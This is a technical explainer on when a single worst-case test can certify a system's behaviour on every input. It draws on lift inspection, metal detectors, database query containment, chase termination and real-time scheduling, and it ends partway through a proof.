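# When testing one worst-case input certifies behaviour on every input

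## What does it mean for one test to cover every input?

A test normally shows only how a system behaves on the input tried. Sometimes, though, one well-chosen test can establish how the system behaves on every possible input. This depends on being able to order the inputs by difficulty, and on the system passing every easier input whenever it passes a harder one. Database theorists and designers of real-time software and sorting hardware rely on versions of this reasoning. It also bears on how far anyone can trust tests of a trained neural network, which has too many possible inputs to list.

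The simplest case is a lift whose car has a mass of 800 kg, hangs at rest from a single cable and may carry up to 600 kg. The tension in the cable is the total mass times the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s², which is 9,800 newtons with 200 kg aboard and about 13,700 newtons with 600 kg. Adding load never lowers the tension, so a cable that holds at 600 kg would also hold at every other permitted load.

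Lift inspectors use this reasoning. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which governs new lifts, prescribes a static test at 1.25 times the rated load. Inspectors must then check that the tests caused no distortion or deterioration that could impair the lift's use. Without this check, passing the test would not show that the lift can carry lighter loads in service, because the test itself could have weakened the cable.

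### Ordering the inputs

Let X be the set of all inputs the system may receive. An *input order* on X is a relation, written x ≤ y and read "y is at least as hard as x", such that x ≤ x for every input x, and x ≤ z whenever x ≤ y and y ≤ z. Two different inputs may tie, and the order may leave some pairs uncompared. If an input to the lift records the load's position and weight, one may want to rank 600 kg by the left wall above 300 kg by the left wall, without comparing loads by the left wall with loads by the right wall.

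A system with a numerical output f(x) is *monotone* if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), so the output never falls as the input moves up the order. Cable tension, for example, is monotone in load. A property is *downward-closed* if, whenever it holds on an input, it also holds on every easier input, as "the cable holds" does.

A system is monotone exactly when the property "f(x) ≤ c" is downward-closed for every limit c. If f is monotone, then x ≤ y and f(y) ≤ c together give f(x) ≤ f(y) ≤ c. Conversely, if the property is downward-closed for every c, it is downward-closed for c = f(y). The input y meets that limit, so any easier input x does too, which means f(x) ≤ f(y). A tester who cares about only one limit therefore needs less than monotonicity. For example, the cable's tension could rise and fall as the load grew, and "the cable holds" would still be downward-closed as long as the tension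 always stayed below the breaking point.

A *hardest input* is an input w that is at least as hard as every other, meaning x ≤ w for all x in X. An input can have nothing above it without being a hardest input. In the order that doesn't compare left with right, nothing lies above 600 kg against the left wall, but this load is not a hardest input because it can't be compared with the loads on the right. Some sets have no hardest input. Without a rated load, for example, every load would have a heavier one above it.

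If a property P is downward-closed and w is a hardest input, then P holds on w exactly when P holds on every input in X. If P holds on every input, it holds on w, since w is one of them. Conversely, suppose P holds on w, and take any input x. Since x ≤ w and P is downward-closed, P holds on x.

Success on w is thus a *certificate*, a check whose success proves a claim about every input in a stated set, including those not tried. Failure on w is just as informative, since w is an input the system may really meet. Failure in the inspectors' test at 1.25 times the rated load is less informative, because for the lift above that load is 750 kg, which nobody may put in the car. A cable that holds 750 kg holds every permitted load, but a cable that snaps at 750 kg might have held 600 kg. Testing beyond the permitted range is therefore cautious, but it rejects some sound systems.

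### When a single test is not enough

When no hardest input exists, several tests may together cover every input. A *covering set* is a set T of tests such that every input in X is no harder than at least one test in T.

A lift has two oil-filled shock absorbers, or buffers, at the bottom of its shaft, one beneath the car and one beneath the counterweight. An inspection form from the City of Minneapolis pairs the car's buffer with a full load and the counterweight's buffer with an empty car. An empty car does the least to hold back a descending counterweight, so a lighter load is harder for the counterweight's buffer, while a heavier load is harder for the car's. If an input is a buffer together with a load, the order doesn't compare inputs across the two buffers, so there is no hardest input, but the two tests form a covering set. Under the EU directive, inspectors likewise operate the safety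 devices both with the car empty and at maximum load.

A set of tests T *suffices* for a property if the property holds on all of X whenever it holds on every test in T. The set T suffices for every downward-closed property exactly when it is a covering set.

One half repeats the earlier proof. If T is a covering set, then every input x has some test t in T with x ≤ t. If P holds on all of T, it holds on t and therefore on x.

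For the other half, suppose T is not a covering set. Then there is an input x₀ such that x₀ ≤ t is false for every t in T. Let Q be the property "not at least as hard as x₀", so Q holds on x when x₀ ≤ x is false.

- Q is downward-closed. Suppose Q holds on y, and x ≤ y. If x₀ ≤ x were true, then x₀ ≤ y would follow by the second rule for orders, and Q would fail on y after all. So Q holds on x.
- Q holds on every test in T, by the choice of x₀.
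- Q fails on x₀, because every input is at least as hard as itself.

Every test passes, and the property still fails on an input the system may meet. So T does not suffice.

Q describes a realistic fault that sets in at x₀ and persists on every harder input, as when a cable snaps at 500 kg but the heaviest test load was 499 kg. A single test can therefore certify every downward-closed property only if it is a hardest input. Someone who knows more about the system than that its property is downward-closed may need fewer tests.

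### Detection, where the faintest case is the hard one

A detector or alarm that responds to a faint signal also responds to a stronger one, so success on the faintest signal that matters covers every stronger signal. This is the reverse of the earlier direction, but the same proof applies if x ≤ y means "y is at least as hard to detect as x", because the faintest signal is then the hardest input.

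Food factories test metal detectors this way, by passing a small metal sphere through them. In a freefall detector, where the product drops through a tube, the position of the sphere matters. According to FoodNavigator's *Sartorius Intec explains detection sensitivity in freefall metal detectors* (2016), the manufacturer Sartorius Intec measured the field and found that sensitivity falls with distance from the edge. Its head of detection research said the signal at the edge was up to 2.5 times as strong as in the centre. The sphere should therefore go through the middle, because one that trips the alarm at the edge might not trip it an inch or two further in.

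An example from the same industry shows that a plausible order can be wrong. Among spheres of one metal, those with more metal give a stronger signal, but this doesn't extend to wires, because their signal depends on the angle at which they pass. In the worst case, as a detector maker explains in FDBusiness' *Fortress*, a wire may give no more signal than a sphere of the same diameter. A long wire can therefore contain far more metal than the test sphere and still go undetected. A successful test with a 2 mm steel sphere at the centre covers larger spheres of the same steel, but it doesn't establish whether the detector would find a wire 1 mm thick, whatever its length.

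### Orders without a scale

Load and signal strength are quantities, but many inputs, such as databases, have no such scale. These inputs can be given a richer kind of order based on the *homomorphism*, a map from the objects of one structure to those of another that keeps every stated fact true.

Suppose structure A contains Ann, Bob and Carol, with two facts: Ann manages Bob, and Bob manages Carol. Structure B contains only Zoe, with the single fact that Zoe manages herself. Mapping Ann, Bob and Carol to Zoe turns both facts in A into "Zoe manages Zoe", which is true in B, so the map is a homomorphism. There is no homomorphism from B to A, because nobody in A manages themselves.

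We write A ≤ B when there is a homomorphism from A to B. Both rules hold, because mapping every object to itself is a homomorphism, and so is following one homomorphism with another. The one-person structure B is above every structure whose only facts are about who manages whom, however many people that structure contains, so the hardest input under this order can be the smallest one.

Some yes-or-no questions, such as "Does anyone manage a manager?", are *preserved under homomorphisms*, meaning that if the answer is yes in one structure, it is also yes in any structure to which the first one maps. "The answer is no" is then a downward-closed property, so a no on B would imply a no on every structure below it in the order. For this question, the answer is yes on both A and B, so testing B does not give a certificate. Database theory uses this order to let one database stand in for all of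 them.

### A worst input exists, but which one is it?

Any fixed system with finitely many inputs and a numerical output has a worst input, namely one that gives the largest output. This is trivially true and rarely useful. The useful claim concerns a whole class F of systems, and it differs from the trivial one only in the order of its words:

- For each system f in F there is an input w such that f(x) ≤ f(w) for all x.
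- There is an input w such that, for each system f in F, f(x) ≤ f(w) for all x.

In the first statement, w may change from system to system, and finding it may mean running each system on every input. In the second, the tester can name w before knowing which member of F is being tested. One can always turn the trivial claim into an order after the fact by ranking inputs according to the system's own outputs. The system is then monotone and its worst input is the hardest, but writing down the ranking requires already having the outputs that the ranking was meant to make unnecessary to collect.

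This gap affects engineers of real-time software, which must finish its work before fixed deadlines. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, surveys ways to bound how long a program can run. If engineers knew the worst input and the worst starting state of the machine, they could find the longest running time by timing the program once under those conditions. In general, though, both are unknown and hard or impossible to determine. At the time of the survey, most of industry timed some of the possible runs and noted the longest, a method that generally underestimates the worst case.

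Common sense does not always give the right order. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, a program can finish later when its next instruction is in the cache, a small fast memory for recently used instructions, than when it is missing. The processor predicts which way a branch in the program will go and fetches instructions ahead of time. A wrong prediction partly ruins the contents of the cache, and repairing the damage can take longer than handling a miss that would have prevented the prediction. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that on processors of this kind it is unsafe to assume that one can identify a worst state from which to start measuring.

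A general method for finding bad inputs does not necessarily find one that is bad for every program. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item as a pivot, splits the rest into those below and those above it, and then treats each part in the same way. Lopsided splits make it slow. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes a program that produces lopsided splits on purpose. It leaves the values of the items undecided until quicksort compares them, and then fixes them so that the pivot falls below almost everything else. This forced the version in Digital Unix 4.0 to make about n²/4 comparisons to sort n items, and the technique works on almost any quicksort, even one that picks its pivots at random. But each list it produces is built against one program during one run. When McIlroy turned the technique on insertion sort, a different method, it forced only n − 1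 comparisons, the fewest an adversary could force.

### Three conditions

A single test can stand for all inputs when three things are in place.

1. *A valid order.* The relation obeys the two rules, takes in every input the system may meet, and does not depend on having first run the system on all of them.
2. *A property that respects it.* For the system under test, the property in question is downward-closed.
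3. *A known hardest input.* The tester can name it and run it. Failing that, the tester can name a covering set small enough to run.

The second is usually the hardest to establish, because test runs alone can't show it unless they cover nearly every input. For the cable, it follows from physics.

Drug regulators have written something close to these conditions into their rules. A manufacturer that sells a medicine in several strengths may want to test how well only the weakest and strongest keep over time, which is called bracketing. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that bracketing assumes the extremes represent everything between them. A middle strength that spoiled faster than either extreme would break this assumption. The guidance also rules out bracketing if the manufacturer cannot demonstrate that the chosen strengths are the extremes. The ICH, an international body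 that harmonises drug rules, included a similar condition in an April 2025 draft on stability testing. When choosing batches to study a medicine in use, a manufacturer may take a worst-case or bracketing approach "with justification". The final guideline appeared on 26 November 2026 with several changes from the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026).

*A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) treats such assumptions as explicit hypotheses, which state what must be assumed to conclude from a successful test that the program is correct. Stronger hypotheses allow a smaller test set, and the three conditions are strong enough to reduce it to one test.

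Without a known worst-case input, a tester can sample inputs or search for bad ones. A random sample supports an estimate of how often the system fails on inputs drawn in the same way, but it can easily miss a rare bad input. A search like McIlroy's proves that a fault exists if it finds a bad input. If it finds nothing, there may be no fault, or the search may have been poor. McIlroy warns that even the figures from successful searches measure the effect of one particular adversary, not the ultimate worst case.

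In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Running all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the multiplier as a *black box*, running it on chosen inputs without inspecting its workings, can therefore only sample. This is the reason for Dijkstra's maxim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The maxim is too strong if taken literally, because trying every input of a finite set does prove a function correct, as Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The covering result includes such exhaustive testing as a special case. Someone who knows nothing about how the inputs relate can compare each input only with itself, so every property is downward-closed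 and the only covering set is the whole of X. For the multiplier, this means running all 2⁵⁴ multiplications.

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart answered the maxim in 1975 by proving, in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors if the rule for choosing tests is both reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, and valid if at least one of those test sets exposes a fault whenever the program has one. Showing that a rule had both properties was difficult. According to the 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, *Test Coverage and Adequacy*, researchers soon recognised that no computable rule has both in general, and they turned to workable approximations.

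The covering result does not contradict that finding, because it does not apply to programs in general. For a program whose property is downward-closed, the rule "include a hardest input" is both reliable and valid, because success on that input means success on every input. But a tester cannot use the rule to find out whether a program is of that kind. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope lay in not treating the mechanism as a black box, and that advice still holds for the second condition.

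## Why can one database answer for all databases?

The way a query is written can guarantee that its answers carry over from one database to another. One small database can then be enough to settle a question about every database. Two constructions are used for this, at opposite ends of the order based on homomorphisms. A *canonical instance* is built from the question itself and maps into every database relevant to that question. The *critical instance* is a database that every other database maps into.

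### Facts, queries and homomorphisms

A *fact* names a relation and the objects it holds between, as Flight(Oslo, Rome) does for a direct flight from Oslo to Rome. A *database* is a finite set of facts. A *conjunctive query* is a list of facts with variables in place of objects, and it asks which objects make all of them true at once. For example, the query

Q₁(x) ← Flight(x, y), Flight(y, x)

asks for every city x that has a direct flight to some city y and a direct flight back. The part before the arrow, the head, fixes what the query returns, and the part after it is the body. If the database contains Flight(Oslo, Rome), Flight(Rome, Oslo) and Flight(Rome, Cairo), the query returns Oslo and Rome.

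To find Oslo, the database software sets x to Oslo and y to Rome. We can treat the body of the query as a tiny database whose objects are x and y. The assignment is then a homomorphism, because it turns both facts in the body into facts of the real database. Running a conjunctive query therefore means searching for homomorphisms from its body to the database.

Conjunctive queries are preserved under homomorphisms. Suppose a query returns Oslo on a database D because of a homomorphism f from its body to D, and let h be a homomorphism from D to another database E. Applying f and then h gives a homomorphism from the body to E, so the query returns h(Oslo) on E. The homomorphism h may rename or merge cities, but it must leave unchanged any city the query names.

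### The Chandra–Merlin test

A query Q₁ is *contained* in a query Q₂ if, on every database, every answer to Q₁ is also an answer to Q₂. Containment matters when database software replaces a slow query with a faster one, because two queries are interchangeable exactly when each is contained in the other. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (Sternbach and Cohen, 2026) cites an industrial study in which roughly a third of more than 3,100 query rewrites proposed by large language models changed the results.

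In 1977 Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin found a test that needs only one database:

1. Turn each variable of Q₁ into a constant, so that its body becomes a database. This is the canonical instance of Q₁.
2. Run Q₂ on that database.
3. Look for the head of Q₁ among the answers. Q₁ is contained in Q₂ exactly when it is there.

Take Q₁ from above, and let Q₂ ask for the cities from which one can take three flights in a row:

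Q₂(x) ← Flight(x, u), Flight(u, v), Flight(v, w)

Replacing x and y in Q₁ with constants a and b gives the database {Flight(a, b), Flight(b, a)}. The test is whether Q₂ returns a on this database. It does, because one can fly from a to b, back to a, and to b again. So on every database, a three-flight trip can start from any city with a return connection.

To test whether, conversely, Q₂ is contained in Q₁, we run Q₁ on the canonical instance of Q₂, which is {Flight(a, b), Flight(b, c), Flight(c, d)}. Q₁ does not return a, because there is no flight from b back to a. This database is therefore a counterexample, and Q₂ is not contained in Q₁.

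To prove that the test works, let D₁ be the canonical instance of Q₁, and let a be the constant or list of constants in its head.

- Suppose Q₁ is contained in Q₂. Q₁ returns a on D₁, since matching each variable with its own constant makes the whole body true. Containment holds on every database, including D₁, so Q₂ returns a on D₁ too.
- Conversely, suppose Q₂ returns a on D₁. Take any database D and any answer c to Q₁ on D. A homomorphism from the body of Q₁ to D produced this answer, and since D₁ is that body with its variables renamed, there is a homomorphism from D₁ to D that sends a to c. Q₂ is preserved under homomorphisms, so it returns c on D.

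In the covering result's terms, an input is a database paired with an answer to Q₁ on it, and the property is that Q₂ also returns this answer. Like the faintest case for the metal detector, D₁ is the hardest case for Q₂ because it contains the facts that Q₁ needs and nothing else that might help Q₂.

The only property of Q₂ that the proof uses is that it is preserved under homomorphisms. If someone else guaranteed this property, a tester could run Q₂ as a black box. But the tester must be able to inspect Q₁, because they build the database from it.

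The test can be slow even though it uses a single small database. Chandra and Merlin showed that deciding containment is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the length of the queries. Sternbach and Cohen point out that the test is still convenient, because any database system can already run a query on a small database.

The test also assumes that answers are sets, so repetition does not matter. Suppose one query finds cities with a flight out using the condition Flight(x, y), and another uses both Flight(x, y) and Flight(x, z). The two queries always return the same set of cities. But if the software lists a city once for every match, a city with two outgoing flights appears twice in the first list and four times in the second. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide containment of conjunctive queries when repetitions are counted, which *Containment of Conjunctive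 Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) lists as a long-standing open problem.

### Which questions carry over?

Combining several conjunctive queries with "or" gives a *union of conjunctive queries*. It is also preserved under homomorphisms, because whichever part succeeded on the first database also succeeds on the second. First-order logic covers statements built from facts with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all", where the last two range over objects. By the *homomorphism preservation theorem*, a first-order statement is preserved under homomorphisms exactly when it is equivalent to one that uses only "and", "or" and "there is". *Homomorphism Preservation Theorems for Many-Valued Structures* (Carr, 2024) notes that such statements amount to unions of conjunctive queries.

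The question "Does every city have a flight out?" does not qualify, for instance. A database where the answer is yes maps into a larger one that adds a city with no flights out, and the answer in the larger one is no.

The original theorem covers all structures, finite and infinite, but databases are finite, and a statement might be preserved among finite structures but not among infinite ones. The standard proof does not carry over to the finite case because it relies on compactness, a property of first-order logic that fails when only finite structures are considered. *An Improved Homomorphism Preservation Theorem From Lower Bounds in Circuit Complexity* (Rossman, 2016) lists two closely related theorems that fail in the finite case: the Łoś–Tarski theorem, about maps that embed one structure in another, and Lyndon's theorem, about maps that reach every object of the target. But in 2008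 Benjamin Rossman had proved, by entirely different methods, that the homomorphism theorem still holds for finite structures.

Some questions outside first-order logic are also preserved under homomorphisms. One example is "Is there a round trip of any length?", because a homomorphism maps each leg of the trip to another flight. The theorem therefore gives a complete answer only for first-order questions.

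### What inequalities and negation cost

A homomorphism may merge two objects, so a query that requires two objects to differ is no longer preserved. Let Q₁ ask whether there are two flights in a row, and let Q₂ ask whether any flight connects two different cities:

Q₁() ← Flight(x, y), Flight(y, z)

Q₂() ← Flight(u, v), u ≠ v

The empty head means that the query only answers yes or no. On the canonical instance {Flight(a, b), Flight(b, c)}, Q₂ answers yes. But a database might hold only Flight(e, e), a sightseeing flight that lands where it took off. On that database, Q₁ answers yes and Q₂ answers no, so Q₁ is not contained in Q₂ and the test on the canonical instance gives the wrong result.

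The remedy is to test every way of merging the variables of Q₁. Three variables give five patterns: all different, x = y, x = z, y = z, and all equal. Q₂ answers yes on the first four resulting databases but no on the fifth, {Flight(a, a)}, which exposes the failure.

These five databases form a covering set. In any database where Q₁ is true, some match sends Q₁'s variables to objects. Merging the variables that the match sends to the same object gives one of the five databases. That database maps into the larger one in a way that keeps different objects different, so the map preserves inequalities. If Q₁ has inequalities of its own, the tester leaves out the merging patterns that violate them.

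The number of patterns grows quickly, from 5 for three variables to 52 for five and 115,975 for ten. Order comparisons such as x < y need even more tests, one for each possible ordering of the variables and any constants in the queries. Three variables alone have 13 orderings, counting ties. Badia and colleagues recall that containment with inequalities is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP. Roughly, the tester must check that *for every* pattern *there is* a match.

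Negated facts in a query cause a different problem, because adding a fact to the database can remove an answer. For example, a database that satisfies "there is a flight" may not satisfy "there is a flight with no return flight". The canonical instance of the first query, {Flight(a, b)}, satisfies both queries, so it doesn't distinguish them. A tester must also try {Flight(a, b), Flight(b, a)}, which satisfies only the first.

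It is enough to try all databases with no more objects than Q₁ has variables. Suppose a larger database is a counterexample, meaning that Q₁ has an answer there that Q₂ lacks. Delete every object except those matched to Q₁'s variables in producing that answer. Q₁ still has the answer, and Q₂ still lacks it, because any match that produced it now would also have worked before the deletion. The smaller database is therefore a counterexample too. But the number of databases to try still grows quickly. Even for a single relation between pairs, two objects allow 2⁴ = 16 databases and three allow 2⁹ = 512.

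Sometimes containment with negation holds only because of an argument by cases. If a two-flight trip starts inside a visa zone and ends outside it, some flight on that trip leaves the zone: the second if the stopover is inside the zone, and the first otherwise. Badia and colleagues study databases whose facts may have more than two degrees of truth, and they find that in several such settings negated facts make containment no harder. The visa example suggests why. If the stopover belongs to the zone only to a small degree, neither case fully establishes the conclusion, so arguments by cases fail and only a single direct match can establish containment.

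The single test also fails when values can be missing. In SQL, two unknown values never count as equal. Sternbach and Cohen take a family tree in which Alice has a child, Bob, and an unknown parent. One query returns pairs of a parent and a child who also has children, so it returns "unknown, Alice". A second query returns pairs of a parent and a child, but its body mentions the parent twice. It can't match an unknown parent in both places, so it doesn't return that pair. The first query is contained in the second when records are complete, but not when values are missing. The known test used 64 databases, one for each subset of six variables left blank in the canonical instance. Sternbach and Cohen show how to work out which blanks can matter, and in this example two databases suffice.

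### The chase

The second construction deals with rules that a database must satisfy. Meier, Schmidt and Lausen (2009), in *Stop the Chase*, describe a travel agency that wants every city reachable by plane to have an outgoing flight in its database. Leaving out the distances that the agency also stores, the rule is

Flight(x, y) → ∃z Flight(y, z)

where ∃z means "there is some z". The *chase* is a procedure that repairs a database to fit such rules. It looks for facts that match the left side of a rule and adds the facts on the right, inventing a placeholder object wherever the rule only says that something exists. It repeats this until no rule calls for anything more.

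If the chase halts, its result satisfies the rules and maps into every other database that contains the original facts and satisfies the rules. The result is a canonical instance for the facts and rules together, so a conjunctive query that succeeds on it succeeds on all of those databases. If the chase doesn't halt, it produces no finished database to query.

Two of the several versions of the chase behave very differently under testing. The *oblivious chase* applies a rule once to every match, even if the database already satisfies the rule there. The *restricted chase* skips matches where the rule is already satisfied. Grahne and Onet (2013) illustrate the difference in *Anatomy of the chase* with the rule R(x, y) → ∃z S(x, z) and the facts R(a, b), R(a, c) and S(a, d). The restricted chase adds nothing, because S(a, d) already satisfies the rule for both matches. The oblivious chase adds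 two facts, S(a, z₁) and S(a, z₂), one for each match.

Anyone who wants to use a set of rules on data they haven't yet seen needs to know whether the chase will halt on every database.

### The critical instance

The critical instance contains one fact for each relation in the rules, with the same constant, written \*, in every position. If the relations are Employee, with one position, and WorksIn, with two, the critical instance is {Employee(\*), WorksIn(\*, \*)}. Every database that uses these relations maps into it, because replacing all constants with \* turns each fact into one that the critical instance contains.

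Marnette proved in 2009 that if the oblivious chase halts on the critical instance, it halts on every database. *Restricted Chase Termination* (Carral, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The proof has to track how the chase made each placeholder. Knowing that every database maps into the critical instance is not enough, because an endless chain of flights also maps into the single fact Flight(\*, \*). If a rule with variables x and y creates a placeholder when x is a and y is b, the placeholder is named f(a, b), where f is a different letter for each "there is" in each rule. Names can be nested, as in f(b, f(a, b)).

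1. Start the chase on a database D and, separately, on the critical instance. Replacing every constant in D by \* turns its facts into facts of the critical instance.
2. Whenever a rule applies in the chase of D, the same replacement gives a match in the chase of the critical instance. The oblivious chase never skips a match, so it applies the rule there too. The placeholder f(a, b) in the first chase corresponds to f(\*, \*) in the second. Every fact in the chase of D therefore has a counterpart.
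3. If the chase of the critical instance halts, it contains finitely many names. A name with k stars can come from at most nᵏ names in the chase of D, where n is the number of constants in D. So the chase of D also has finitely many names and finitely many possible matches, and it must halt.

For example, suppose that every employee works in something, and that whatever someone works in is a department:

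Employee(x) → ∃y WorksIn(x, y)

WorksIn(x, y) → Department(y)

On the critical instance, the oblivious chase adds WorksIn(\*, f(\*)) and Department(f(\*)), then halts. It therefore halts for every firm. Since f(\*) contains one star, a firm with 5,000 employees gets at most 5,000 invented departments.

Running the chase in this way can be more accurate than inspecting the rules for loops. *Acyclicity Notions for Existential Rules and Their Application to Query Answering* (Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with five rules of a kind common in ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. An earlier check called joint acyclicity, which considers each variable of a rule separately, finds a possible endless loop in these rules. But on the critical instance the chase halts after creating three objects, because the facts that would restart the loop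 never appear together.

If a rule mentions a constant, the critical instance needs more facts. Consider

Flight(x, Paris) → ∃z Flight(z, Paris)

On Flight(\*, \*) this rule never applies, since \* is not Paris. But on Flight(Oslo, Paris) the oblivious chase creates a new city with a flight to Paris, applies the rule to that city, and continues forever. The test misses this because step 1 replaces Paris with \*. The solution is to keep every constant that appears in the rules, replace only the others with \*, and include every fact that can be built from \* and the kept constants. This gives four facts about flights here instead of one. With c constants in the rules, a relation with k positions needs (c + 1)ᵏ facts.

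In *The Chase in Lean*, Gerlach (2026) used this version of the critical instance in a machine-checked proof. The proof covers a family of tests that run a chase-like procedure on the critical instance to show that the real chase halts on every database. Gerlach wrote it because published results on chase termination had contained subtle mistakes, even where the intuition seemed simple.

### A rule that defeats the critical instance

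The restricted chase builds smaller databases, which makes it attractive in practice, but Marnette's theorem does not hold for it. The travel agency's rule, written with a general relation R, is enough to show this:

R(x, y) → ∃z R(y, z)

On the critical instance {R(\*, \*)}, the rule requires some z with R(\*, z). Since z = \* satisfies this, the restricted chase stops at once. On {R(a, b)}, the rule requires some z with R(b, z), but none exists, so the chase adds R(b, z₁), then R(z₁, z₂), and so on forever.

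For the restricted chase, the order is still valid and the critical instance is still a hardest input in it. The second condition fails, because halting is no longer a downward-closed property. Step 2 of the proof fails because the restricted chase may apply a rule in D but skip the corresponding match in the critical instance. Extra facts can stop this chase. If we add R(b, b) to the database {R(a, b)}, the rule is already satisfied everywhere, so the chase never applies it. The critical instance is especially likely to satisfy the rules already because it contains every possible fact about \*.

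Even on a single database, whether the chase stops can depend on the order in which it applies the rules. In *About the Multi-Head Linear Restricted Chase Termination*, Gerlach, Larroque and colleagues (2025) add the rule R(x, y) → R(y, y) to the one above and start from a single fact, R(a, b). If the new rule is applied first, it adds R(b, b) and the chase stops. If the old rule is always applied to each fact before the new one, the chase goes on forever, even though it eventually deals with every match.

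A tester can still run the oblivious chase on the critical instance. If it halts there, both it and the restricted chase halt on every database. As with the overloaded lift, failing the test does not prove that the restricted chase would run forever on some database. *Restricted Chase Termination for Existential Rules* (Karimi, Zhang and You, 2020) describes rules for laboratory keys, abstracted from a real ontology, that such a test rejects needlessly. Anyone with a key can enter some lab that the key opens, and anyone who can enter a lab has a key that opens it. A chase that does not check whether a rule is already satisfied keeps adding new labs and keys in turn. Starting from one person with one key, the restricted chase adds one lab under these two rules and then halts, because the key the person already has opens that lab.

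### Replacing the one database with a search

The restricted chase has no critical instance, so researchers looked for kinds of rules simple enough to analyse in another way. *A Single Approach to Decide Chase Termination on Linear Existential Rules* (Leclère, Mugnier and colleagues, 2018) gave the first positive results, for rules with a single fact on the left. When such rules also have a single fact on the right, it is enough to consider databases with just one fact.

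*All-Instances Restricted Chase Termination* (Gogacz, Marcinkowski and Pieris, 2019) extended this to two broader classes, again with one fact on the right of each rule. A rule is *guarded* if one of the facts on its left contains all the variables on that side. *Sticky* rules may connect several facts on the left through a shared variable, but the variable's value must then appear in the new fact and in every fact later derived from it.

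For guarded rules, Gogacz and colleagues proved that if any database makes the restricted chase run forever, some database without cycles does too. Requiring no cycles excludes databases like {R(\*, \*)}, where a loop can satisfy a rule by accident. They could then express the question as a statement about infinite trees in a logic that an algorithm can decide. For sticky rules, they showed that an endless chase exists exactly when there is one shaped like a path, which they call a caterpillar. A Büchi automaton, a simple machine that reads infinite sequences, can check whether such a caterpillar exists. In both cases an algorithm searches through infinitely many databases of a restricted shape, instead of testing only the critical instance.

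Rules with several facts on the right are harder, because a chase might run forever only by neglecting some rule indefinitely, which a proper chase is not allowed to do. Gerlach and colleagues solved the case with one fact on the left in 2025. According to Larroque and Manière's *Will My Favorite Chases Terminate if Evaluating Conjunctive Queries Does?* (2026), the guarded and sticky cases with several facts on the right remained open. They also constructed a class of rules for which an algorithm can answer every conjunctive query, but no algorithm can tell whether the chase halts on all databases. The result holds for the oblivious chase, the restricted chase and two other common versions.

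### One test can take forever

Even where the critical instance works, the chase on it may run forever. A tester who waits long enough will see the chase halt if it ever does, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will.

No method can remove this difficulty in general. Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved in 2014 that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every set of rules, whether the oblivious chase halts on every database. Carral and colleagues explain that the proof turns a three-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, into a set of rules whose chase on the critical instance halts exactly when the machine does. An algorithm that decided whether the chase halts would therefore also decide which of these machines halt, and no algorithm can do that.

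Termination is even harder to check for the restricted chase. Trying all orders of applying the rules in parallel, and waiting for all of them to finish, can fail to confirm that it halts on a given database. Carral and colleagues show that for some rules every order finishes, but the number of steps has no upper limit across the different orders, so the waiting never ends. They also prove that even a device that could tell which ordinary programs halt could not decide whether the restricted chase always halts.

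Practical tools use a cautious check. Cuenca Grau and colleagues run the chase on the critical instance and stop as soon as a placeholder's name contains the same letter f inside itself, as in f(f(\*)), since a rule has then been applied to something derived from its own output. Only finitely many names lack such repetition, so the check always ends. If it finds no repetition, the chase halts on every database; otherwise, the chase may run forever or halt a few steps later. Even this check can take time doubly exponential in the size of the rules.

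## When is the heaviest load the worst case for a computer's schedule?

The critical instance fails for the restricted chase because extra facts change which rules that procedure applies. A scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which program runs next, also makes choices that depend on its input. Engineers who must show that every program will meet its deadlines would like to test only the case where all the programs are ready to run at once and each takes its longest possible time. This case is provably the worst for one common kind of scheduler, but with other kinds a lighter load can make the computer finish later.

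### Fixed priorities on one processor

Real-time software consists of *tasks* that repeatedly request the processor, and each request creates a *job*. A task has a longest run time C and a period T, the shortest time between two of its requests. A job's *response time* is the time from its arrival to its completion, and it must not exceed the task's deadline.

Under fixed-priority scheduling, every task has a permanent rank, and the processor always works on the highest-ranked unfinished job. A higher-ranked job that arrives in the meantime interrupts the current one, which resumes later. Suppose a computer has three tasks, from highest to lowest rank:

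| Task | Run time (ms) | Period and deadline (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | 4 |
| Control | 2 | 6 |
| Logging | 3 | 12 |

Sensor and control jobs can interrupt a logging job in infinitely many arrival patterns. Liu and Layland proved in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973) that checking one pattern is enough, because a job's response time is longest when it arrives at the same moment as a job from every higher-priority task. They called this moment a *critical instant*.

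The theorem assumes that the tasks are independent, so no job waits for another's data or for a lock that another holds. It also assumes that a higher-priority job can interrupt a lower-priority one at any moment, and that no task's deadline is longer than its period. The proof in Chen's *Schedulability of Sporadic Tasks on Uniprocessor Systems* (2017) moves arrivals earlier one task at a time. Suppose a logging job arrives at time a, after the previous logging job has finished, and finishes at time f.

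1. Let s be the last moment, at or before a, when no earlier sensor or control work was left over. Between s and a the processor was busy with such work, so a logging job arriving at s would still have finished at f. Its response time would have been f − s, which is at least f − a.
2. Suppose the first sensor job after s arrives late. Move it and all later sensor jobs forward by the same amount, so that the first one arrives at s. Every stretch of time that begins at s now contains at least as many sensor jobs as before. The logging job finishes once the processor has had time for it and for all the higher-priority work that has arrived, so it cannot finish sooner than before.
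3. Do the same for the control task. All three jobs now arrive at s, and the logging job's response time is at least as long as it was originally. Packing later jobs as closely as the periods allow, and giving each its longest run time, can again only add work.

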